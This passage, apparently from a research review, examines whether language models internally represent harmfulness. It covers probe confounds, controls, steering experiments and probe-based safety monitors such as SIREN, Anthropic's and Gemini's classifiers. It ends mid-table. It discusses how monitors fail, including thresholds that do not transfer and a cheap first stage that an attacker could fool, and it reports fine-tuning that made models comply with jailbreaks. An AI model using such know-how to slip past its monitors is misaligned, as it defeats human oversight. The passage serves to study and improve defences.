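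*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) examined direct preference optimisation (DPO) in four models, including Llama-3.1-8B, and concluded that lower activation of toxic neurons explains only part of the reduction in toxicity. The changes that steer a model away from toxic output may be more spread out than they first seemed. *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024) found that DPO on English pairs also reduced toxicity in other languages, and traced this to neurons that respond to toxic text in several languages. This fits the idea of a shared representation, though the study covered only high- and medium-resource languages.

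Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on up to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The models began to comply with new harmful requests, even though their internal representation of those requests' harmfulness, as measured by harmfulness scores, hardly changed.

A small experiment points the other way. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, used DPO to make Gemma-3-1B less toxic, and then trained new probes to see how well its hidden states still revealed toxicity. The result depended on what had chosen the preferred outputs:

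| Source of the preferences | Toxic replies after DPO | AUROC of newly trained probes |
|---|---|---|
| A separate text classifier | 11% | 0.770 |
| One probe on the model's own hidden states | 14% | 0.926 |
| Ten such probes | 15% | 0.992 |

Before training, 23% of replies were toxic. After DPO on ordinary preferences from a text classifier, toxicity was noticeably harder to read from the hidden states, so bypassing the model's representation of toxicity isn't the only possible outcome. Wehner and Fritz ran each condition once and describe the results as noisy. A less toxic model also produces fewer toxic replies to test the probe on, which makes the AUROC less certain. Their experiment is a reason to check the representation after training, but it doesn't show that DPO usually erases it.

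### What carries over to guard models

All these results come from models that generate text. A guard model only outputs a verdict, so one cause of failure to act, the conflict between helping and refusing, should be absent.

In a guard that writes "safe" or "unsafe", the path from hidden state to verdict is also short. Each word's logit comes from multiplying the last hidden state h by a list of weights for that word, so the gap between the two logits is

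u − s = (w_unsafe − w_safe) · h

This has the same form as the harmfulness score, with a direction fitted to the verdict by training. The guard therefore already contains a probe of its own last layer. An action failure can occur if the threshold is wrong, if the verdict weights point in a poor direction, or if a middle layer separates the prompts but later layers lose the distinction.

To tell these cases apart, a developer could take prompts of one kind, such as those in Tamil, and compute two AUROCs, one from the guard's verdict scores and one from a probe on its hidden states:

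| Verdict scores | Probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Action failure: the threshold is in the wrong place for these prompts |
| Low | High | Action failure: the hidden states contain information that the verdict doesn't use |
| Low | Low | Representation failure, unless the probe used the wrong layer or too little data |

HaloGuard's many false alarms in Indic languages would be a good test case. All the Indic scores may have shifted upwards, or the guard may have been unable to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports error rates, which don't show which of these happened.

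Comparing a guard with a probe on another model also can't show whether the guard failed to recognise harmful content or failed to act on it. On persuasive jailbreaks that had worked on Qwen2, Latent Guard caught 75.0% and Llama Guard 3 caught 17.8%. On jailbreak templates, Latent Guard caught 53.5% and Llama Guard 3 caught 91.4%. But Latent Guard used Qwen2's hidden states, not Llama Guard's. Llama Guard may have represented the persuasive prompts it missed as harmful and still written "safe", or it may not have represented them as harmful at all.

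The right experiment would test whether a probe on a guard's hidden states can tell violations the guard wrongly labelled "safe" from content it correctly labelled "safe". If the probe can, the hidden states contained information that the guard didn't use in its verdict.

There is little direct evidence of this kind. *LLM Guardrails Probing*, a collection of probes on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, comes closest. It includes probes for Qwen3Guard and YuFeng-XGuard that sort prompts into the guard's correct flags, correct passes, false alarms and misses. But it is a set of research files, not a peer-reviewed paper, and its results table covers only models that were not fine-tuned as guards. So it can't show whether guards mostly fail to recognise harmful content or fail to act on it.

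In the table, a probe on Google's Gemma-2-2B, trained on English examples, had an F1 (averaged over the safe and unsafe classes) of 0.81 in English but only 0.46 in Russian. The area under its precision-recall curve, which like AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, fell only from 0.93 to 0.89. The probe still ranked the Russian texts fairly well, so much of the drop in F1 probably came from using a threshold that suited English. For another Gemma model, that area fell from 0.94 to 0.72, so a new threshold alone would not be enough.

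## How can one tell whether a model really represents harmfulness?

Much of the evidence that chat models recognise harm without acting on it comes from probes, or from harmfulness directions used as probes. Training a probe finds some difference between two sets of prompts, and harm is rarely the only difference. The harmful prompts may also differ from the harmless ones in vocabulary, sentence form or source, so scores that separate the two sets do not by themselves show that the model represents harmfulness.

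### A probe that detects grammar

Here is an invented training set:

| Prompt | Label |
|---|---|
| Explain how to poison a flatmate with cleaning products. | harmful |
| Write a message threatening my neighbour. | harmful |
| Describe how to break into a parked car. | harmful |
| Which cleaning products are dangerous to mix? | harmless |
| What does a locksmith charge? | harmless |
| How do I get limescale off a kettle? | harmless |

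The harmful prompts among these six are all instructions and the harmless ones are all questions, so a probe that only detected instructions would classify all six correctly. It would do just as well on ten thousand more prompts collected in the same way.

This can happen even if the hidden states represent harm perfectly. Suppose each hidden state has two numbers. The first is 10 for an instruction and 0 for a question, and the second is 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one. The harmful training prompts are all at (10, 1) and the harmless ones are all at (0, 0). The harmfulness direction runs from the harmless average to the harmful one, so it is (10, 1) divided by its length, or about (0.995, 0.100). Two new prompts would get these scores:

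| Prompt | Correct label | Hidden state | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain how to get limescale off a kettle. | harmless | (10, 0) | 9.95 |
| How can I make my flatmate ill with fumes? | harmful | (0, 1) | 0.10 |

The probe's AUROC is 1 on prompts like those in the training set, which overstates what it has learned about harm. Its AUROC is 0 on these two prompts, although the hidden states contain more information about harm than that score suggests. If the training set had equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts in each grammatical form, the averages would be (5, 1) and (5, 0). The direction would then be (0, 1), which ignores grammar.

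### *False Sense of Security*

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested how far real probes depend on cues like these in *False Sense of Security*. (They are not the Wang and colleagues who studied refusal in 14 languages.) They trained probes on the last token's hidden state at the last layer of chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. In the main test, the harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, and the harmful ones came from one of two public collections.

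On new prompts from the same collections, the probes were right more than 98% of the time. The team then tried out-of-distribution data, in this case prompts from collections that the probes had not trained on. A good probe would flag almost nothing in Dolly, which contains ordinary requests, and almost everything in HarmBench and AdvBench, which contain harmful ones. These are the shares that some of the probes flagged:

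| Chat model | Harmful training prompts | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 10.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | BeaverTails | 20.8% | 16.5% | 21.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 5.8% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTails | 14.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |

A badly placed threshold could explain some of the misses in the Llama rows, where the probes flagged more harmful prompts than harmless ones. It can't fully explain the top row, where the probe flagged a tenth of the harmless prompts and none of the harmful prompts in HarmBench.

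Sentence form is probably part of the reason. ForbiddenQuestions and most of BeaverTails consist of questions, while Alpaca consists mainly of instructions. A probe could separate these datasets by classifying questions as harmful. It would then classify the instructions in HarmBench and AdvBench as harmless and some of the questions in Dolly as harmful.

To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues ran three studies. In the first, they replaced the probe with a naive Bayes classifier, which uses no language model and only counts how often words and short phrases occur in harmful and harmless training prompts. Its accuracy on prompts from the training collections was between 84% and 100%, and usually above 95%. A high score on those collections therefore can't show that the probes relied on anything other than words, though this result doesn't prove that they did rely on words.

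In the second study, GPT-4o rewrote harmful prompts as harmless ones with the same grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe that had learned to detect harm should have classified the rewritten prompts as harmless.

The third study took these harmless rewrites and had GPT-4o reword them, which changed their form but kept their meaning. The table shows accuracy for probes trained with Alpaca as the harmless data. The correct verdict is "harmful" in the first column of results and "harmless" in the other two:

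| Chat model and source | Original | Harmless rewrite | Rewrite, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, AdvBench | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Gemma-3-4B, HarmBench | 98.6% | 24.5% | 90.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AdvBench | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HarmBench | 99.3% | 21.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, AdvBench | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, HarmBench | 99.5% | 36.5% | 100.0% |

Across the collections in the second study, the probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of the harmless rewrites, which were about things like baking, and flagged the rest as harmful. Rewording the same requests removed most of these false alarms, so the verdicts must have depended heavily on wording. In the third study, the probes also flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which include one about killing a Python process.

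The paper does not test the probes on the harmful originals reworded in the same way. If the probes stopped flagging those too, wording would explain nearly all of their behaviour, but if they still flagged them, they would have learned something about harm as well.

The rewrites may also be a bit odd. The instructions to GPT-4o suggest turning "launder money" into "lauder clothes", though "lauder" isn't an English word. A probe could flag a strange sentence partly because it is unlike anything in the harmless training data.

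### The same models, asked directly

Wang and colleagues also asked three of the chat models whether each prompt was harmful. The models were between 96.5% and 100% accurate on Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench, so the probes' failures on unfamiliar collections don't show that the models were unable to recognise harm.

The comparison is less clean than it looks, because the team asked the models about the original collections and not about the harmless rewrites. Somebody needs to check whether the models also recognise that the request about bread is harmless. (They probably do.)

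Asking a model whether a prompt is harmful also changes the model's input. The added instruction may lead it to compute something about harm that it wouldn't compute if a user simply sent the prompt. Correct answers therefore show that the model can judge harm, but they are weaker evidence that the judgement is present in its hidden states during an ordinary conversation, where a probe has to find it.

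The paper argues that hidden states mainly reflect structure. In its plots, harmful prompts and their harmless rewrites fall close together. But the plots come from principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the data vary most, so, like the silhouette score, they can mostly reflect differences unrelated to harm.

The probes had little chance to learn that structure was irrelevant, because their training data contained no harmless rewrites. Wu and Wei did train on matched pairs, and with enough labels their probes learned to separate the harmful member from the harmless one. *False Sense of Security* is therefore strong evidence against probes trained on convenient public datasets, but much weaker evidence about what a better-trained probe could find.

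### Thirty-nine checkpoints of one model

If a probe detects something that a model has learned about harm, it should fail on a model that hasn't learned anything. Maruyama and Pace tested this in an August 2026 forum post, *Harmfulness Directions in OLMo*. The post covers 39 published checkpoints (copies saved during training) of the open model OLMo 3 7B, from the random starting weights to the finished chat model.

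At each checkpoint, a harmfulness direction was computed for each of seven BeaverTails categories, including violence, drug abuse and privacy violation. Each direction ran from the average hidden state of 1,000 harmless Alpaca prompts to that of 1,000 harmful prompts. All the hidden states came from layer 15, which was chosen because it had worked best in the finished model.

On new prompts from the same sources, AUROC was already around 0.9 or above near the start of training. Even a model with random weights, which has learned nothing about violence or privacy, gives each token its own list of random numbers, and its layers scramble these lists without completely erasing them. Prompts that contain different words therefore produce different hidden states, so a direction can detect words that are common in one set and rare in the other.

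To remove this cue, Maruyama and Pace had a language model rewrite the test prompts with different vocabulary but the same meaning. At early checkpoints, AUROC fell to roughly 0.6 to 0.8 in some categories. For violence and privacy it stayed close to its maximum, even with random weights, so the rewritten prompts must still have contained some other cue.

The rewriting instructions may have introduced differences between the harmful and harmless prompts that are unrelated to harm. They required the language model to keep the length and punctuation of the harmful prompts similar to those of the training set, but did not require this for the harmless prompts. If the harmful prompts were mostly questions, they would have kept their question marks. The instructions also allowed "obscure slang" in the harmful prompts but suggested formal and technical terms for the harmless ones. A direction could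 pick up either difference without representing harmfulness.

The next test used the datasets from *False Sense of Security*. When AdvBench and HarmBench prompts were compared with harmless rewrites that have the same structure, AUROC was this time near chance at random initialization. It then rose fairly steadily with training, as one would expect if the model was gradually learning something relevant. When the harmless prompts were instead the reworded versions, whose structure differs, AUROC was again high early in training.

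This result also softens the conclusion of Wang and colleagues. Their probes flagged most of the harmless rewrites, but the rising AUROC in OLMo means that later checkpoints more often ranked the harmful originals above the rewrites. Some of the false alarms may therefore come from the choice of threshold. However, the two versions still differ in words like "bomb" and "bread", and a trained model may have learned that "bomb" often appears near other violent words without judging the request as a whole.

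Maruyama and Pace also shuffled the labels "safe" and "unsafe" at random and retrained the direction, repeating this 20 times. The average AUROC was 0.51, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. At later checkpoints, though, individual runs scored far above or below 0.5. Trained hidden states have so much structure that a slight accidental imbalance in the shuffled labels can correlate with a real difference between the datasets. A single shuffled run would therefore be a poor control.

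### When the directions begin to affect behaviour

Maruyama and Pace also tested whether the directions affect what the model does. Using a technique called steering, they added directions from six checkpoints to the hidden states of the finished chat model, at strengths from −2 to 2. A separate language model classified each reply as a refusal, a relevant answer or gibberish.

Directions from the earliest checkpoints mostly produced gibberish, and rescaling them didn't give reliable control over refusals. From about step 100,000 of a first training stage that ran to at least 900,000 steps, adding a small amount of the direction began to change the refusal rate predictably. Directions taken after the model's chat training had much stronger effects.

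The timing is only approximate because all the directions were applied to the finished model. The same post shows that harmfulness directions shift between stages of training, with the largest shift when chat training begins, so an early direction might fail because the finished model represents the information along a different direction. Steering the early checkpoint wouldn't easily establish the timing either, since a model that hasn't learned to refuse has no refusals to change.

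Adding the direction also had a larger effect than subtracting it. Without steering, the chat model refused about 31% of an even mixture of harmful and harmless prompts. Adding the direction could raise refusals to nearly 100%, which means the model was refusing harmless requests too. Subtracting it lowered refusals only modestly. The direction clearly influences refusal, but refusal seems to depend on other things too, which fits the earlier finding by Zhao and colleagues that harmfulness and refusal are separate.

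### A high AUROC in 12 small models

*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) reports a more favourable result for probes. The study covers 12 models from four families, with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. A direction trained on just 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts reached an average AUROC of 0.982.

Each model family included a base model without chat training, an ordinary chat model, and a chat model whose weights had been edited to remove the refusal direction. The AUROC for the edited models was within 0.003 of that for the ordinary chat models. Whatever the probe detected was still present after the edit, as we would expect if recognising harm and refusing are different steps.

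Llorente-Saguer noticed that every harmful training prompt, all of them from AdvBench, ended in a full stop, while almost none of the harmless ones from Alpaca did. A classifier that looked only at the last character would have had an AUROC above 0.99 without detecting harmfulness, so the study removed final punctuation before doing anything else. This problem is a particular concern for probes trained on the last token, which may well be the punctuation mark.

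Other differences in form could remain. The direction transferred well to two harmful collections that it hadn't trained on, and here is its average AUROC for each combination:

| Harmful prompts | Against Alpaca | Against harmless XSTest prompts |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.992 | 0.998 |
| HarmBench | 0.961 | 0.979 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.962 | 0.975 |

The XSTest prompts were easier to tell from harmful prompts than the ordinary requests in Alpaca were, even though they sound dangerous and so should have been harder. One possible reason is that most XSTest prompts are questions, whereas most of the harmful prompts, like the Alpaca prompts, are instructions. The invented training set at the start had the same flaw. The study compares its directions with a random direction and a few other simple scores, but none of these counts words or checks whether a prompt is a question.

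A classifier with a high AUROC can also perform poorly in use. The 9-billion-parameter version of ShieldGemma had an AUROC of 0.939 in the study, but its recall at a false positive rate of 1% was only 0.304, so it would have missed about 70% of the harmful prompts. The best kind of direction had an average recall of 0.797 on the same test at the same false positive rate.

A classifier can have a high AUROC and still miss most harmful prompts at a low false positive rate. Suppose it scores 100 harmless prompts and 10 harmful ones. Three of the harmful prompts score higher than everything else, and the other seven score below nine of the harmless prompts but above the remaining 91. Of the 1,000 pairs of one harmful and one harmless prompt, 63 are in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 0.937. A false positive rate of 1% allows one false alarm, and at that threshold the classifier catches only three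 of the ten harmful prompts.

### One model, several harmfulness directions

Even a probe that detects harm may not have found the feature the model uses. Llorente-Saguer extracted hidden states from chat models in two ways, taking either the maximum of each dimension over all the prompt's tokens or only the state at the last token of the chat template. Both methods gave directions with an average AUROC of about 0.99, but the two directions were 73° apart, where 90° would mean no overlap.

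Removing the last-token direction from the hidden states lowered AUROC by 0.19 to 0.40 for probes that used the last token, but changed it by at most 0.02 for probes that used all the tokens. So "the harmfulness direction" depends on how a researcher probes the model. Llorente-Saguer accepts this limit and says that finding the mechanism would take steering experiments or a method that breaks hidden states down into smaller features.

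The OLMo results suggest the same conclusion. The directions for the seven harm categories were related but never merged into one, and the privacy direction stayed well separated from the others. A probe for harm in general may therefore combine several things the model represents separately.

### Probes against word counts

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) provides the fairest comparison between probes and words, using four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The probes were trained on XSTest, where both safe and harmful prompts contain alarming words. For example, "How can I kill a Python process?" has a counterpart about killing a person. Each probe was tested on a type of prompt it had not seen in training.

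A classifier that used only short sequences of characters from the text reached an AUROC of 0.728, while the probes on hidden states reached 0.878 to 0.931. A gap this large is good evidence that hidden states contain something relevant beyond spelling and vocabulary, and base models have it before refusal training.

The probes' advantage over the text classifier shrank on OR-Bench, a separate collection of toxic prompts and harmless prompts that sound harmful. The text classifier scored 0.640 and the probes scored 0.669 to 0.840. The probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful, compared with 0% to 3% of ordinary requests. They seem to respond partly to harm and partly to how harmful a prompt sounds.

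Tsatsos also found that a threshold chosen on one dataset can fail badly on another. With the threshold set to catch 90% of the harmful XSTest prompts, the probe on the largest model caught only 34% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts, although its AUROC there was 0.840. *False Sense of Security* reports accuracy on an unfamiliar dataset, which can therefore understate how well a probe ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones.

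Word counts can be a hard baseline to beat. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that a bag-of-words classifier, which ignores word order, reached an AUROC of 0.834 to 0.846 on a test where the paper's probes scored between 0.750 and 0.995.

### Five controls

A convincing claim that a model represents harmfulness needs several controls, because each one excludes a different explanation.

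The simplest control is to repeat the whole procedure on an untrained copy of the model. If AUROC is 0.9 with random weights, 0.95 with trained weights is little evidence that the model represents harmfulness. A researcher who can't get early checkpoints can randomly initialise the same architecture. This control can't rule out shortcuts that depend on training, such as recognising that a prompt is about crime in general.

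A word-count baseline has to use the same training and test prompts as the probe, and the gap between their scores matters more than the probe's score alone. The baseline should also include punctuation and sentence form, which ordinary word counts can ignore. Testing in another language helps rule out shared vocabulary as an explanation. The direction that Aziz and colleagues took from ten widely used languages also worked in Amharic, which is hard to explain by shared vocabulary. However, a translated instruction keeps its form as an instruction, so the direction could still reflect that form rather than harmfulness.

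The third control is matched pairs. Wu and Wei extended them to jailbreaks by placing both members of a pair inside the same role-play or the same encoding, so that a probe couldn't predict the label from the disguise. It is better to include pairs in the training data as well as in the test, because a probe trained without them may fail the test because its training data didn't rule out form as a cue.

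Testing on out-of-distribution data exposes the quirks of a single source, provided that the new source doesn't share them. AdvBench and HarmBench prompts were written by different people, but both sets are phrased as instructions, so training on one and testing on the other won't show whether a model relies on that phrasing. Researchers should report AUROC as well as accuracy, so that a misplaced threshold isn't mistaken for a missing representation.

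The last control is an intervention, such as steering. A random direction of the same strength should not have the same effect. A rise in refusals isn't specific enough, so the better test is the one by Zhao and colleagues, in which the harmfulness direction changed the answer to a question about harm. The four main probing studies described here ran these controls:

| | Untrained model | Word counts | Matched pairs | New datasets | Intervention |
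|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | no | yes | in the test only | yes | no |
| Maruyama and Pace | yes | no | in the test only | yes | yes |
| Llorente-Saguer | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Tsatsos | no | yes | in training and test | yes | no |

None has all five. Together, Tsatsos's word baseline and the steering results in OLMo make it likely that models represent something close to harmfulness. But the two results concern different models and directions, so nobody has yet shown in one experiment that a probe outperforms a word baseline, works on new data and detects a signal that the model uses.

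### Why a failed probe doesn't prove absence

A probe that performs poorly may have had too few labels. Wu and Wei estimate that a probe trained to tell true statements from false ones needs 8,200 labels to get halfway from chance to its best possible score on the smallest Qwen2.5 model, and 240 on the largest. With 1,000 labels, their curve for the smallest model implies an AUROC of about 0.53, which most people would call a failure. With a million labels, the measured AUROC for the same model was 0.82.

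The probe may also use the wrong layer or token. The best layer differs between models and languages, and Doda (2026) found in *Before the Last Token* that probes using only the final token can miss signs of harm that are visible at earlier tokens.

A linear probe can fail even with the right layer, the right token and unlimited data. Suppose the hidden states of harmful prompts are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and those of harmless prompts are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both classes have the same average, (0, 0), so subtracting one average from the other gives no harmfulness direction. No straight line separates the classes either. Multiplying the two numbers gives 1 for every harmful prompt and −1 for every harmless one, and a more flexible probe could learn to do this. But a very flexible probe might compute the answer itself from the words, and its success would then be weak evidence that the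 model represents harmfulness.

To argue that a model has no usable representation of harm in, say, Amharic, a researcher would have to try several layers, tokens and kinds of probe, with enough labels for the scores to level off. It would help to show that the same procedure can detect something else in the same Amharic prompts, such as whether they concern medicine or money, because otherwise the procedure may be at fault. The researcher should also ask the model, in Amharic, which requests are harmful. If it answers correctly, the information is available somewhere in the model, even if the probes missed it.

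## What helps when the representation exists, and what helps when it does not?

If a model's hidden states separate harmful from harmless prompts but its verdicts don't, a developer can leave the model unchanged and attach a small classifier to the hidden states. That classifier only has to detect a distinction the model already represents. If the hidden states don't separate the prompts, the classifier has nothing to detect, and the developer has to change the model or choose another one.

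### SIREN reads every layer

A guard that writes "safe" or "unsafe" computes its verdict from its last layer. Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM Safety From Within* that this wastes useful information in the earlier layers, and built a guard called SIREN to use it.

SIREN leaves the language model frozen. For each layer, it averages the hidden states over all the tokens in a text and trains a linear probe on the resulting list of numbers. The training loss penalises large weights, which pushes most weights towards zero. SIREN then keeps only the numbers with the largest weights, taking enough of them to cover a set share of the total weight. The paper calls these safety neurons. Suppose a layer has four numbers, with weights 3, −2, 0.5 and 0.5. Ignoring the minus sign, the weights add up to 6, so their shares are 50%, 33%, 8% and 8%. If SIREN has to cover 80% of the total, it keeps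 the first two numbers.

It then weights each layer by how well its probe did:

α = (f − f_min) / (f_max − f_min)

Here f is the F1 of that layer's probe on validation data, and f_min and f_max are the scores of the worst and best layers. If three layers score 70, 75 and 79, their weights are 0, 0.56 and 1, so the worst layer contributes nothing. SIREN multiplies the selected numbers by their layer's weight, joins them into one list and passes it to a small neural network, which outputs the classification. For a model with 4 billion parameters, training adjusts about 14 million.

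The team trained SIREN on four general-purpose models and compared each version with a guard that Alibaba or Meta had fine-tuned from the same model. Average F1 on seven test sets was:

| General-purpose model | Guard fine-tuned from it | Guard's F1 | SIREN's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3Guard | 81.7 | 85.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Llama Guard 3 | 70.7 | 85.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3Guard | 83.4 | 86.7 |
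| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama Guard 3 | 77.0 | 86.3 |

SIREN had an advantage in all four comparisons because it trained on 236,528 examples from the training portions of the same seven datasets. It could therefore learn what is labelled harmful in each dataset, while the guards follow their developers' policies. On Qwen3-4B, more than half of SIREN's lead comes from OpenAI's moderation data, where it scored 91.2 against the guard's 78.3. Its average lead on the other six datasets is 1.7 points, and the guard did better on two of them, ToxicChat and WildGuard.

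It is also hard to tell how much the extra layers contribute. The best single-layer probe on Qwen3-4B scored about 79, some 8 points below SIREN, but those probes were linear and SIREN's final classifier isn't. In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) put a non-linear classifier on only the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B. They got an F1 of 82.7 on BeaverTails and 83.5 on Aegis 2.0, compared with SIREN's 83.8 and 82.9 on the same model. The scores aren't strictly comparable, because SIREN's F1 is an average over the safe and unsafe classes. Still, a non-linear classifier trained on the right labels may account for much of the gain.

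Think is a fairer test because SIREN hadn't trained on it. It consists of human-labelled reasoning and replies that three reasoning models wrote in response to harmful prompts. SIREN beat the guards there too, by an average of 11.2 points for the largest models. It also caught more harmful passages than a version of Qwen3Guard designed to check text as a model writes it. But that comparison counts only harmful passages, so it doesn't show how often SIREN would have interrupted harmless ones.

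The paper estimates that a guard needs about four times as much computation as SIREN, which seems wrong. It counts one pass through the model for each of the four tokens that a guard writes, and a single pass for SIREN. But the first pass processes the whole prompt, while each later pass processes only one token. With a 128-token prompt, the guard processes 131 tokens and SIREN processes 128, a saving of about 2%. SIREN needs much less computation only if it reads the hidden states of the chat model it protects, which has to process the prompt anyway.

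### Anthropic's retrained layer

Anthropic tested this kind of sharing in 2025 on its Claude 3 Sonnet family of models. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained detectors to flag requests for help with biological weapons. They used about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmless.

Some of the detectors were linear probes. Another reused all of the chat model's computation before the final layer, then ran its own retrained version of that layer, which output "harmful" or "not". The original layer stayed in place to generate replies.

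The team compared these with standalone classifiers built from smaller models. The test included jailbreak techniques missing from the training data and prompts that had drawn harmful replies from a Claude model during earlier attacks. The team measured performance using AUROC restricted to false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, since a classifier with more false alarms would be of little use in a product.

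| Detector | Extra computation, as a share of the chat model's | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the average hidden state | 0.1% | Below a standalone classifier costing 0.6% |
| Probe with a moving average | 0.1% | Between standalone classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| Probe after an added question about harm | 3% | Similar to the moving-average probe |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | About level with a standalone classifier costing 25% |

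Anthropic keeps the architecture confidential, so the figures of 0.1% and 4.25% are only illustrative.

The two cheapest probes differ in how they handle long prompts. The moving-average probe gives every token a score s and updates a running value, m:

new m = 0.5 × s + 0.5 × old m

The prompt's score is the highest value that m reaches. Take a prompt of 1,000 tokens in which ten consecutive tokens ask for something dangerous. If those ten score 0.9 and the rest score 0.05, the average score is only 0.06, but m climbs to 0.90 by the end of the dangerous passage. (The other probe averages hidden states instead of scores, but the dangerous passage gets diluted in much the same way.)

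Cunningham and colleagues also tried retraining the last 2, 4, 8 and 16 layers and found no clear improvement over retraining only the last one, so the final layer's input seems to have already contained most of the information.

A detector that uses little compute can also screen prompts for one that uses more. The average compute per prompt is the first stage's compute plus the second stage's compute multiplied by the fraction of prompts passed to it. Suppose a probe uses 0.1% of the chat model's compute and passes 5% of harmless prompts to a classifier as large as the chat model. Screening harmless prompts then takes 0.1% + 0.05 × 100%, or 5.1%, of the chat model's compute. In Anthropic's study, the best two-stage systems cut compute more than tenfold with no significant loss of performance.

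Some of these systems did slightly better than the more compute-intensive classifier alone, probably because the two stages make different mistakes. If each stage wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts and the mistakes are independent, only 0.01% of harmless prompts get flagged by both.

But an attacker who can fool the low-compute first stage never reaches the second. The people who wrote the test's jailbreaks were attacking other classifiers, so the study doesn't show how well the probes would work against someone trying to fool them.

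### Probes in production

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Anthropic's follow-up, describes a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4 that is closer to real use. Its threshold was set to refuse only 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. At that setting, the probe resisted attacks nearly as well as separate classifiers, one of them built on Claude Haiku 4.5. The separate classifiers' errors also overlapped less with the probe's than with one another's, so the probe works well in combination with them.

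The probe stopped improving after training on about a quarter of the available data. Its labels were scores from a larger classifier, so it could learn from degrees of harm as well as yes-or-no verdicts.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, say that their findings informed the misuse probes now running in public versions of Gemini. Working on requests for help with cyberattacks, they found that existing probes failed when inputs changed from short to long, and that new probe designs fixed this. The new designs also read hidden states, so the hidden states for long inputs presumably still contained the information, and the older probes had failed to extract it.

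The probes needed both better designs and varied training data to handle long prompts, multi-turn conversations and deliberate attacks together. Pairing a probe with a language model prompted to act as a classifier gave the best accuracy for the money.

### Where the advantage disappears

Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, compared probes and guards on more equal terms than the SIREN study did. They trained four kinds of probe and a 7-billion-parameter text classifier on the same 20,000 labelled replies, and included an unmodified Qwen3Guard in the comparison. They tested all of these on replies that the chat model Qwen2.5-32B wrote to two kinds of jailbreak. The probes read that model's hidden states.

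| Monitor | AUROC | Recall | False positive rate (target: 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.982 | 98.6% | 19.0% |
| Rolling probe | 0.971 | 96.2% | 12.2% |
| Fine-tuned text classifier | 0.995 | 98.3% | 6.2% |
| Qwen3Guard, 4 billion parameters | 0.996 | 96.8% | 5.6% |

The rolling probe averages the scores of 16 consecutive tokens and uses the highest average in the reply. Both probes have a high AUROC, but they produced two to four times as many false alarms as intended. The thresholds came from only 51 safe replies, so a single reply shifts the measured rate by 2 percentage points. But the text classifiers used the same sample, and their false alarm rates were much closer to the target.

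The probes' main advantage is that they add far less computation. Qwen3Guard added about 755,000 times as much as the rolling probe. When the monitors checked replies as the model wrote them, the rolling probe also flagged fewer safe replies (1.7% versus 5.8%), but it caught slightly fewer harmful ones (91.3% versus 94.8%).

Probes lose their compute advantage if they can't read the hidden states of the model that writes the reply. Guan and colleagues ran replies from smaller models through Qwen2.5-32B to get hidden states for the probes. By the paper's count, that extra pass takes about eight times as much compute as running Qwen3Guard. The probes were also less accurate. On replies from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the mean probe's AUROC was 0.844, compared with 0.978 for Qwen3Guard. On replies from a small reasoning model, the rolling probe scored 0.887 and the fine-tuned text classifier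 0.955.

These results don't flatly contradict SIREN's, since neither paper tested the other's method. Guan and colleagues used probes that read a single layer, and they tested every monitor on jailbreaks that were absent from the shared training data. SIREN combines layers, and its main test used the datasets it was trained on.

A monitor can also compensate for a chat model that has stopped refusing harmful requests. The team trained a 14-billion-parameter model with DPO to resist jailbreaks, then fine-tuned it on harmless instructions, which raised the jailbreak success rate from 5.8% to 50.0%. Blocking the replies that the rolling probe flagged lowered the rate to 4.2%, while refusals of harmless prompts rose only from 10.8% to 12.4%. Again, the probe used the hidden states of Qwen2.5-32B, so this doesn't show that the fine-tuned model still represented harm. Qwen3Guard worked at least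 as well in a similar test on a smaller model, so a developer who can't access the hidden states can use an ordinary guard model.

### The same labels on different models

Collecting more labels may not be enough to fix a classifier that does badly in some language, and *LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) shows why. The team built a classifier for Singapore, where people mix English, Chinese, Malay and Tamil online, often in the same sentence. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and only the small classifier that takes those numbers as input is trainable.

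The team trained the same classifier on embeddings from different models. These were the F1 scores on Singlish, the local mixture based on English, and on Tamil:

| Embedding model | Singlish | Tamil |
|---|---|---|
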